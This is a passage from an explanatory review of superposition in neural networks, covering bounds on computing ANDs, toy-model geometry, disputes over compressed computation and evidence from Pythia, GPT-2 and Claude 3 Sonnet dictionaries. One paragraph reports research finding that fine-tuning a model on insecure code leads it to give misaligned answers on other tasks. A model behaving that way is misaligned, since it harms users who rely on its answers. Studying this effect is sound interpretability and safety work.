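The bound is close to the best possible. Adler and Shavit construct networks that carry out any assignment exactly with on the order of $\sqrt{N}\log N$ neurons when at most two input features are active, and their lower bound is of order $\sqrt{N\log N}$. In the simplest part of the construction, each AND has its own random set of neurons, which receive signals from both of its input features. A bias of $-1$ cancels the signal unless both features are active. The sets overlap, so the network needs a further step to remove interference. Features that take part in very many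 ANDs would cause too much interference, so the construction handles them separately.

### Sharing neurons among all pairs

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study one task, computing the AND of every pair of features. In their one-layer network, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of $-1$. Its output is the number of active features in its subset minus one, or zero if none are active. To read the AND of a given pair, one averages the outputs of the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

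Suppose each subset includes each feature with probability $p$. There are three cases:

- If both features of the pair are active, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1. Other active features that happen to be in the subsets raise the average by about $(k-2)p$.
- If only one is active, a neuron in the average fires only when its subset also contains an unrelated active feature. The average is about $(k-1)p$.
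- If neither is active, a neuron needs two unrelated active features in its subset, and the average is about $k^2p^2/2$.

A smaller $p$ reduces all three errors but leaves fewer neurons to average, because only about $p^2m$ neurons have both features in their subsets. Hänni and colleagues choose $p = \log^2 n/\sqrt{m}$, which leaves about $\log^4 n$ neurons for each pair and makes the error shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{m}$.

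For example, with 10,000 features, 4,096 neurons, $p = 1/4$ and at most two features active, any given pair shares about 256 neurons. If both of its features are active, the average over those neurons is exactly 1. If one of them is active together with an unrelated feature, about a quarter of the 256 neurons fire and the average is near $1/4$. A cutoff at $1/2$ gives the wrong answer only if the unrelated feature is in the subsets of at least half of those neurons. A Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for the probability of such coincidences, puts this below $1.3 \times 10^{-15}$. There are about $10^{12}$ ways to choose the pair, its active member and the unrelated feature, so with probability above 99.8%, a random choice of subsets works for all of them and makes all 50 million ANDs readable from the 4,096 neurons.

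This depends heavily on sparsity. With three active features, one from the pair and two unrelated, the average rises to about $1/2$ and the cutoff fails. Smaller subsets would solve this but require more neurons.

The theorem by Hänni and colleagues covers any fixed number of active features and any error tolerance, but the width it guarantees is of order $\log^8 n$. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log^8 n$ is about 25 billion for a million features. The calculation in the example gives about 5,500 neurons for a million features when two are active, so the theorem's figure gives little information about the width needed in practice.

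So far, each input feature has had its own coordinate. In a real network, the features would usually arrive in superposition, and each neuron would add up interference from all the features in its subset, most of which are absent. If each subset has about $n/\sqrt{m}$ features, and each feature contributes interference of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ with a random sign, the total is about $\sqrt{n}/m^{3/4}$, which is small only if the width $m$ exceeds roughly $n^{2/3}$. Hänni and colleagues give this width in their abstract, apart from logarithmic factors, and a smaller one, of order $\sqrt{n}$, in one of their theorems. Even at the larger width, the number of ANDs is of order $m^3$.

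### One task and a family of tasks

These numbers don't break the bound of Adler and Shavit, even though at width 4,096 the example has 50 million ANDs, more than the 1.4 million from the formula or the 23 million from the exact count. Shi and colleagues explain that the lower bound is for an architecture that can carry out any task in a large family. The AND of every pair is one fixed task, so the network's parameters don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or where to deliver them.

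The weights in the example are 41 million zeros and ones, but specifying an order for 50 million ANDs takes about 1.2 billion bits. The readouts, which are not included in the neuron count, would have to supply the remaining bits. If the next layer needs to use particular ANDs in particular places, its weights must encode that selection, and the counting argument applies to them.

One might object that a real network can deliver its features in any order it likes. Adler and Shavit therefore also consider tasks that differ only in which $N$ pairs they include. Without errors, most of these need at least

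$$N\log_2\frac{n(n-1)/2}{N}$$

bits. For 1.4 million ANDs chosen from a million features, this is about 18 bits per AND, compared with 19 for a prescribed order. So the order hardly matters when the network computes a small selection of the possible pairs. The bound falls to zero when the selection includes every pair, which is the task that Hänni and colleagues chose. If errors are allowed, the proof for unordered outputs is weaker and gives only a number of bits proportional to $N$.

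Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every AND readable, so computing them in this sense does not require training. For each pair of features, the readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights on the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights have opposite signs. When both features are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel, so after the ReLU the first group has a larger average output than the second. A researcher could use such a readout to find an AND in a network that does not use it, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the network uses the feature.

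### Computing through several layers

A network that computes new features from ones it has already computed also has to keep errors from growing. Hänni and colleagues prove that even when a cutoff perfectly separates present from absent for each of two features, there may be no further layer that makes their AND separable, because the readings for present and absent can be arbitrarily close together.

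Both constructions therefore clean up their activation vectors along the way. Adler and Shavit use feature directions made of zeros and ones, so each coordinate $v$ of the vector should be 0 or 1. Two ReLU steps compute

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v - \tfrac14)\big),$$

which turns any value up to $1/4$ into 0 and any value from $3/4$ upwards into 1. This needs only as many neurons as there are coordinates, and it removes the error completely, so one can chain any number of such networks.

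Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that correct errors. They argue that a network of width $m$ can then imitate a logical circuit with about $m^{1.5}$ features at every stage, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. This estimate assumes a fixed number of active features and ignores logarithmic factors. At width 4,096 it would be about 262,000 features. Shi and colleagues note that the argument is only a proof sketch.

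### The parameter count as a ceiling

A layer has far more parameters than dimensions, so a limit set by the number of parameters still allows many more computed features than dimensions. In the largest GPT-2, the MLP of one layer has about 20.5 million weights. At 16 bits per weight, the exact count allows it to output at most about 15 million ANDs in an arbitrary order, or about 9,000 for each of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions. The proof does not imply that a trained layer comes near this limit.

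The same limit applies to more complicated computations. *Circuits in Superposition*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how to pack $T$ small networks with $P$ parameters each into one large network when at most $k$ of them run on any input. The large network needs about $kTP$ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the number of small networks it can hold grows with its number of weights and not just its number of neurons. Some of the mathematics was wrong, but a note added to the post says the corrections change little about the overall conclusions. In the corrected version, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the main source of error is activity that leaks from the running networks into the idle ones.

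The post summarises the limit as "There is no superposition in parameter space". The parameters must contain at least the minimum number of bits needed to specify each operation. This limit does not apply to activation vectors, because a feature that is absent from an input takes up no room in that input's vector. The weights must contain the instructions for every feature, whatever the input.

### Specialised functions and training

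None of these bounds limits a single function. A function with a regular pattern may need very few parameters even if it has many outputs, as the all-pairs task shows. A trained language model computes one function, so its parameter count doesn't by itself determine how many features it computes. Adler and Shavit call the parameter count "a good estimator" of that number, but their theorems prove this only for the families of tasks they study.

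One suggested way to extend the argument to language models is to shuffle a training text of $r$ words in many different ways. If training on sufficiently different shuffles always produced substantially different functions, the architecture would need on the order of $r\log r$ bits of parameters. Nobody has proved that this condition holds, and even if it does, the result would describe what the architecture can learn rather than what one trained model has learned.

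The constructions also assume that each feature is either present or absent, and that very few are present at once. With $k$ features active, Adler and Shavit's construction needs more neurons by a factor of order $k2^k\log n$, where $k2^k$ is already 10,240 for $k=10$.

These theorems also don't guarantee that training finds such a solution. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found their output-specific sets of neurons in small trained networks, but the outcome can depend on how training measures error. In one small task described in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), training with squared error produced a network that computed half of the features perfectly and the rest not at all.

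## Experiments on small networks whose features are known

Researchers train small networks on artificial data to find out which feature directions training produces. They choose the features themselves, so they can see which ones a network stores and in which directions. These experiments can show that training produces superposition and under what conditions, but they cannot show how common it is in large models. That depends on how rare, useful and correlated those models' features are, which nobody knows.

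### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ numbers and then rebuild the list. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the others, and an active feature has a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

$$h = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and the transpose $W^\top$ measures $h$ along them. A negative entry in the bias $b$ removes small amounts of interference, and a positive one lets the network guess the average value of a feature it does not store. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

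$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i I_i\,(f_i - \hat f_i)^2\right],$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much an error on feature $i$ counts. The input list stands for the activations of an imagined larger network with one neuron per feature, and the experiment tests whether a narrower layer can carry the same information.

Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on $p$. In the example that opens the paper, Elhage and colleagues put five features of different importance into two dimensions. When the features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each is active 20% of the time, the network stores four features as two antipodal pairs, in which the two features point in opposite directions.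 At 10%, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon.

Larger versions behave similarly. With 20 features in five dimensions, each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before, the less important features start sharing dimensions first as $p$ falls, and the most important ones last.

### Dropped, shared or dedicated

The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows why, once the features can differ in importance. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance $I$, and leave out the bias. The network has three natural options:

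- It can drop the second feature. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is $1/3$, so the expected loss is $Ip/3$.
- It can drop the first feature, for an expected loss of $p/3$.
- It can store both in opposite directions. Errors then occur only when both are active, and both outputs are too low by the smaller of the two values. The average square of that smaller value is $1/6$, so the expected loss is $p^2(1+I)/6$.

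Comparing the three, sharing has the lowest loss when

$$\frac{p}{2-p} < I < \frac{2-p}{p}.$$

If the features are always active, no value of $I$ satisfies this. If they are active half the time, the range runs from $1/3$ to 3, and at $p = 0.1$ it runs from $1/19$ to 19. Below the range the network should represent only the first feature, and above it only the second. So the rarer the features are, the more they can differ in importance and still share the dimension.

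Elhage and colleagues checked this by training ten networks for each combination of importance and sparsity and discarding the one with the highest loss. They found the same three regions, with boundaries that looked abrupt, and called the transition a phase change.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for every setting of the two weights, again without a bias, and found that some of the transitions between outcomes are gradual. There is also a fourth outcome, in which both features get the same direction and the network outputs their average for each. For two equally important features that are always active, this outcome has an expected loss of $1/12$, compared with $1/3$ for any of the three options above. A bias would remove the advantage, because the network could then drop one feature and output its average value, which also gives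 $1/12$.

### Fractions of a dimension

To measure sharing in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j \langle \hat w_i, w_j\rangle^2},$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the direction $w_i$ scaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how strongly every feature, including feature $i$ itself, registers along that direction. A feature perpendicular to all the others has $D_i = 1$, and a dropped feature has $D_i = 0$.

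They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The values of $D_i$ were not spread evenly between 0 and 1 but clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the others | Sum of squares, with itself | $D_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | $-1$ | $2$ | $1/2$ |
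| Triangle | 3 | 2 | $-1/2$, twice | $3/2$ | $2/3$ |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | $-1/3$, three times | $4/3$ | $3/4$ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | $0.31$ twice, $-0.81$ twice | $5/2$ | $2/5$ |

The fraction in each row is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. Another cluster appeared at $3/8$, where eight features share three dimensions and point to the corners of a square antiprism, a shape like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees.

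The ReLU explains much of this, since it makes negative overlaps harmless when only one feature is active. The pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron have only negative overlaps. The pentagon packs features more tightly but has positive overlaps of 0.31, so the network needs negative biases to suppress them and longer feature directions to offset what the biases subtract.

The networks divide the space into perpendicular parts and form a small shape in each, rather than one large shape out of all their features. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair on the remaining line. Each feature in the triangle gets $2/3$ of a dimension and each feature in the pair gets $1/2$, instead of all five getting $3/5$. Features in different parts do not interfere with each other, which limits how much interference can build up on one readout.

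Sharing dimensions also made the networks easier to attack. An attacker can change many inputs slightly so that their interference adds up on one output. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

Several outside researchers, including some at DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced the main results, so there is little doubt about how this network behaves. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the neat geometry is partly specific to this network. Even here, the shapes distort when features differ. If one feature of a pentagon becomes more frequent, the other four move away from it. If it becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and the other four form two antipodal pairs.

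### The fourth-moment threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a task they could solve exactly. The network has to output a single number, the weighted sum of squares $\sum_i v_i f_i^2$, using neurons that square their input, and it has fewer neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best bias, the expected loss is

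$$(\kappa - 1)\sum_i \left(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - v_i\right)^2 + 2\sum_{i\ne j}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is the fourth moment $\mathbb{E}[f_i^4]$, which for features scaled this way is also their kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, large values. The first sum is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second is interference. A feature that is rarely active must take large values to have variance 1, so $\kappa$ is large and interference matters less relative to the first sum.

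The threshold comes from asking how much the loss falls when a feature gets slightly more of a dimension. Scherlis and colleagues write $C_i$ for the fraction it has, which is the same quantity as $D_i$. Once the lengths of the directions are optimal, the benefit of a small increase is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = 2\left(\frac{(\kappa-1)\,v_i}{(\kappa-3)\,C_i + 2}\right)^2.$$

If the kurtosis $\kappa$ is above 3, the benefit of giving a feature more of a dimension falls as its share $C_i$ grows, so it can be better to give many features part of a dimension each. If $\kappa$ is below 3, the benefit rises with $C_i$, and the best solution gives whole dimensions to the most important features and nothing to the others. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

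If a feature is active with probability $p$ and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, its kurtosis is $\kappa = 9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. At $p = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is 36, and a feature can still get a fraction of a dimension when its importance is up to 17.5 times lower than the level needed for a whole one.

The figure of 0.6 does not apply to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, in which features are never negative and the network must reconstruct each one separately. But Scherlis and colleagues found the same broad pattern in both models, and with ReLU, GELU (a smoother version of ReLU) and squaring neurons. Frequent features each get a whole dimension or none, while rare features share dimensions.

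The geometry, however, changed with the task. In the sum-of-squares network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group instead of many small shapes. This affects how easily the neurons can be interpreted. When features form antipodal pairs, one can rotate the space so that each neuron responds to only two of them, but when they form one large group, every neuron mixes many features whatever the rotation.

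### Correlated features

Real features are not independent. Elhage and colleagues experimented with features that tend to occur together and found that the network stores them in perpendicular directions if it has room. If it doesn't, it places them close together, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. With even less room, it merges two correlated features into one direction that represents their sum. Features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions.

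Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on real text, in which features are correlated. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as "the". Each input represents a passage, and a feature is 1 if its word occurs there and 0 otherwise.

With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. "Christmas" pointed towards the winter months, so "December" in a passage strengthened the reading for "Christmas", as in Vompa's example. If a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

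In such an arrangement, interference carries information. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when that was the only active word, but in real passages it reached an $R^2$ above 0.5, because other words associated with the band raised the word's output. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of passages containing the word. In similar passages without the word, the negative bias and the ReLU usually kept the output at zero.

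Whether a network uses correlations in this way depends on its width and training. In a simplified version with twelve features correlated in a circle, the network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, switched to antipodal pairs from six to ten, and gave every feature its own direction at twelve. In the network trained on text, the clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Suppressing interference with a ReLU requires each word's vector to have a length of about 1, so the squared weights for all 10,000 words would add up to about 10,000. An arrangement that follows the main correlations in the data needs a total of only $m$, the number of dimensions, so weight decay favors it. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which may help explain why researchers find similar clusters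 and circles in them.

Both mechanisms can operate in one network. In a version with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout. The $m/n$ limit on linear readouts does not apply here because it assumes uncorrelated features.

A circle or map among activation vectors is not by itself evidence of superposition. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The cities' vectors formed a map of the country, although no pair of cities occurred together more often than any other pair. The network had stored two features, the coordinates, in vectors with many more than two dimensions. Removing everything except the coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to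 93%, whereas removing the coordinates lowered it to 22%.

### Neurons that share features

The compressed layer in the first toy model, like the residual stream, has no neurons in the strict sense. When Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU there, features began to line up with individual neurons. When features were frequent, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

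*Toy Models of Superposition* also tested whether a network can compute with neurons that features share. The task was to output the absolute value of each of 100 features, which could now be negative. Since $|f| = \mathrm{ReLU}(f) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-f)$, the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the trained network used its 40 neurons for more than 20 features.

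A neuron in these networks can serve two features with weights that put almost all the interference on one output, where a second neuron can cancel it. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 and $-1/2$ on two features, and output weights of $1/2$ and 2. If the second feature is $-1$, the neuron outputs $1/2$, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and a false $1/4$ to the first. If the first feature is 1, the neuron outputs 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a false 4 to the second. Another neuron then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

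A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough neurons for every feature. Lecomte and colleagues studied small networks of this kind, in work described by Shi and colleagues. The weights start out random, so two features may happen to be strongest on the same neuron before training. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises the result as showing that regularisation or noise can then reinforce the overlap instead of separating the features.

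Such collisions could be common. If every feature settled on a neuron at random, and there were as many neurons as features, about 63% of the features would share their neuron with another. With twice as many neurons, about 39% still would. Changes to training may prevent this. In another comment on the 2022 paper, Jermyn, Hubinger and Schiefer report a way to initialise and train toy models so that each neuron has a single feature, and they suggest that in some cases this may not reduce performance.

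### The dispute over 100 functions on 50 neurons

In 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a task that seemed to show trained computation in superposition more directly. They trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_i)$ for each of 100 sparse features with values between $-1$ and 1. If each neuron handled only one feature, the network could compute 50 of these functions exactly and would ignore the other 50. An ignored feature has an expected squared error of $1/6$ when it is active, so the average over all 100 features would be $1/12$, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, and Braun and colleagues concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

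Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. The network first writes the 100 features into a 1,000-dimensional space along fixed random directions, which are nearly but not exactly perpendicular. A residual connection then passes this vector around the neurons and adds it to their output. Reading the features back along the same directions gives $W_E^\top W_E f$ instead of $f$, where the columns of $W_E$ are the random directions. The target was $f + \mathrm{ReLU}(f)$, so the neurons had to produce the difference:

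$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f) + Mf, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

The entries of $M$ are small, typically about 0.03, but they add a little of every feature to the targets of all the others. This unintentionally gave the neurons a second, linear task.

Three experiments suggest that this mixing causes the advantage. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, sparse inputs no longer gave a loss below 0.083. When they took a network already trained with the mixing and continued training it without the mixing, the loss immediately rose to that level, so the low loss still depended on the mixing after the network had learned its solution. When they used random matrices for $M$, the advantage grew with the size of the entries up to about 0.03.

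The directions the neurons read and wrote also lay mostly within the 50 main directions of $M$. But the explanation is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from $M$ alone beat the simple baseline but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the published curves come from single runs without error bars.

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then changed how training measures error. They kept the 100 features and 50 neurons but removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing. About two features were active on each input. On this task, as mentioned earlier, training with squared error left half the features uncomputed, but training with the fourth power of the error produced a network that computed all 100 about equally well.

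Raising errors to the fourth power weights large errors more heavily than squaring them does. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives the same total squared error as an error of 0.71 on each, but twice the total under the fourth power.

To measure how evenly a network treats its features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the errors across features by their average. If half the features have no error and the other half share the same error, the result is 1. The network trained with squared error scored 0.999. Networks trained with the error raised to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 scored between 0.028 and 0.046, with little variation across ten training runs each.

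They also worked out how the shared solution operates. Each feature connects to a set of five to seven neurons with weights of about 0.34, and to the other neurons with weights of about $-0.02$. Each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately reverse the input weights, so the network recognises a feature by its set of neurons. To test this, they moved the activity that one feature produces onto another feature's neurons. In every pair with sets of equal size, the largest output switched to the second feature.

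The scheme is simple enough to rebuild by hand. Given the sets, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built a network with one weight for neurons inside a feature's set, one for neurons outside it and one overall scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, while a network that computed only 50 features had a loss 28 times as large. Sets they designed themselves worked just as well, provided the overlaps between them were small.

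This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, and the sets resemble the random subsets in the construction by Hänni and colleagues. The computation is only approximate. The outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, because smaller outputs reduce the interference on inactive features. The evidence is weaker for larger networks. With 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were again spread evenly, but nobody has checked whether the network uses the same kind of code.

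In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, a 2026 post by A. Gibson, another small network learned a similar solution to a different task. The network has to output a distribution over a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It gives each token a small set of neurons, and its hidden layer approximately marks every neuron that belongs to the set of an active token. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are in a collection using very little memory but gives occasional false positives. Gibson only partly explains the trained network and cautions that it does not directly reveal what larger models do.

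Training with squared error produced sharing when the task was to store features and in the absolute-value network, but not when 50 neurons had to compute 100 ReLUs. These networks differ in more than their task. For example, the absolute-value network has a final ReLU that removes negative interference, and the 50-neuron network does not. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability they assign to the correct next token, so neither the squared-error result nor the fourth-power result applies to them directly.

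## Evidence that language models hold more features than dimensions

The evidence that language models hold more features than dimensions is indirect because, unlike for a toy network, there is no known list of their features. Direct evidence would require finding more than $m$ features with directions in an $m$-dimensional layer and showing that a readout recovers their values. Most studies have tested part of this and assumed the rest.

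### Word pairs that share neurons

In an early search, described in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for more than 100 properties of text in the MLP neurons of seven models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only a few neurons.

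Word pairs were a likely place to find superposition. A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, but together they mean something that neither means alone, so the model has to recognise the pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. Each layer of the Pythia model with one billion parameters has 8,192 neurons, so a layer that used a separate neuron for each pair could recognise only about one pair in 300,000. Pairs are also easy to store in superposition, because only one pair can end at any given token.

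Gurnee and colleagues chose 21 such pairs and found many neurons that responded to one of them but not to other pairs containing either word. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", but they responded more strongly to some other inputs. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data, because the other phrases that activated one neuron mostly did not activate the other two.

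This is good evidence that a language model can spread a feature over several shared neurons, much as the small network recognised each feature by its set of five to seven neurons. It is weaker evidence that the layer has more features than neurons, because the experiment covered 21 pairs and the rest of the argument relies on a guess about how many pairs a model needs.

The weights provide a second clue. Toy networks use large input weights and negative biases to suppress interference between features, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mainly in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers. But a neuron that detects a single phrase by combining its words also needs a negative bias, so the combination does not prove that these layers hold more features than dimensions.

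Other properties seemed to have neurons of their own. When Gurnee and colleagues set one neuron that responded to French text to zero, the loss (how badly the model predicts the next token) on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model but only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 43 times as many neurons. They suspect that larger models generally divide broad properties among more specialised neurons, which may explain the smaller effect. The smaller effect is not itself evidence of superposition, since these neurons appeared to respond only to French.

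Even that is hard to verify, because a neuron may also respond to something very rare. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the responses of one word-pair neuron using 300 million tokens of text. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe".

### More tokens than dimensions

A language model's output layer compares the final activation vector with one direction for each token and turns the results into probabilities. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, so many of these directions must overlap. If every token counts as a feature, researchers can read the features' directions from the model's file instead of searching for them, and can easily measure how often each feature occurs.

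In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) took this approach with the open model families OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. No token's direction had length zero, so they concluded that the models represent all their tokens in superposition. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width, but the data were noisy and they did not fit a curve.

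Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so we can learn little from this pattern about what training does. Counting tokens as features is also a problem. In the toy model, the same directions are used to write features into the activation vector and to read them out, but a language model's final activation vector need not be a sum of token directions. Earlier layers may have built it from different features, such as "the next word is a verb".

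An output layer with only two dimensions could have 50,257 token directions spread around a circle. The model could then give any token the highest score by pointing its activation vector in that token's direction. We could describe this as 50,257 features, of which one is active at a time, or as a single angle, and the number of tokens gives no reason to prefer either description.

### How loss changes with width

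Liu and colleagues also tested a prediction about loss by training a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They varied the weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay produced networks that stored about as many features as they had dimensions and dropped the rest. Negative weight decay, which in their version pulled every feature direction towards length 1, produced networks that stored all the features.

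When a network drops features, its loss depends on how often they occur. If the $i$-th most frequent feature occurs with probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ above 1, the loss of a network that stores only the $m$ most frequent features falls as $1/m^{\alpha-1}$.

When a network stores every feature, its loss comes from interference and depends on the squared overlaps between directions. Dividing the total-overlap bound by the number of ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average for directions of length 1:

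$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)} \approx \frac{1}{m} \quad \text{when } n \text{ is much larger than } m.$$

In the trained networks, the directions of the most frequent features came close to this minimum, and doubling the width roughly halved the loss. For three very different frequency distributions, the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89, where an exponent of 1 means the loss is proportional to $1/m$. More active features per input raised the loss but did not change the exponent. The rule failed only when frequencies fell steeply, with $\alpha$ above about 1.5.

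To see whether language models follow the same rule, Liu and colleagues measured the loss of the four families on four collections of text and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + L_0.$$

The constant $L_0$ covers loss that does not depend on the model's size, such as loss due to the unpredictability of language. It has a separate value for each combination of family and collection. The fitted exponent $a$ was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. Published results for Chinchilla, another family of models, implied an exponent of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

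This comparison also depends on treating tokens as features. Token frequencies have an $\alpha$ of about 1, for which a network that dropped features would have an exponent near zero, so the measured exponent is much closer to the prediction for superposition. But nobody knows $\alpha$ for the more abstract features inside a language model. If it were 1.9, a network that dropped the features it had no room for would also have an exponent of 0.9.

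The wider models in the study are also deeper. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss due to limited depth should fall at a similar rate in well-proportioned models, but they did not measure that loss separately. They also cite a different theory, in which loss falls as $1/m$ because many parameters do the same job and their independent errors average out. The fit is therefore consistent with superposition but does not rule out other explanations. A stronger test, along the lines Shi and colleagues suggest, would change only the width or the feature frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

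### Interference that recurs across models

In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined whether the interference between features expected from superposition is the same in two models, Pythia-70M and the smallest GPT-2. They used existing sparse autoencoders, each with a dictionary of 32,768 candidate feature directions, and had a language model describe each entry. They then looked for pairs of entries with a cosine similarity above 0.4 but seemingly unrelated descriptions, and kept those with a similar pair in the other model.

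Researchers found 459,229 pairs of entries that interfered with each other but had no obvious link. For example, entries for locations interfered with entries for data types in programming languages. The researchers used two language models to check for less obvious links, and at least one model identified a plausible link for 27.7% of the pairs. A further test matched each of 3,800 interfering pairs with a pair whose descriptions were equally similar but which interfered much less. A model rated the interfering pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The descriptions therefore miss some real connections, but most of the shared interference remains unexplained.

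Some of these patterns extend to larger models. For locations, numbers and scientific terms, text associated with the interfering entries moved the predictions of several Llama and Gemma models towards the target more than random text did. Several other kinds of feature showed no clear effect.

Gong and colleagues conclude in a 2026 conference poster that superposition in large language models is "NOT random". That would fit the toy experiments, in which the data influence which features overlap. But a dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million pairs, so some matches will occur by chance. Overlaps above 0.4 are also too large for crowding alone to explain. Pythia-70M has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, where 32,768 random directions would typically overlap by about 0.04, and by about 0.28 in the worst case. The larger overlaps must have another cause, such as correlations in the text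 or the way the dictionaries were trained, so they are not evidence that the model has run out of room.

Interference may also explain why fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on other tasks. Minegishi and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues describe, propose that strengthening one feature also strengthens others with overlapping directions. They took a mixture of secure and insecure training examples for a small Gemma model and removed the half closest to toxic features. The number of misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when they removed the same number of examples at random. But using a language model to choose which examples to remove worked about as well, so the directions may be close simply because the examples have related meanings.

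### Dictionaries with millions of entries

The largest feature counts come from learned dictionaries. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the dictionary entries have recognisable meanings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers called an entry dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens.

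| Entries in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Anthropic did not disclose the size of the model, but its residual stream certainly has far fewer than 11.7 million dimensions. If each remaining entry were a separate feature, the evidence for superposition would be overwhelming.

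However, the researchers chose the dictionary sizes, and the number of entries in use kept growing as the dictionaries got larger. Templeton and colleagues also assumed superposition rather than setting out to test it, and they chose the method because it suits a model that stores features this way.

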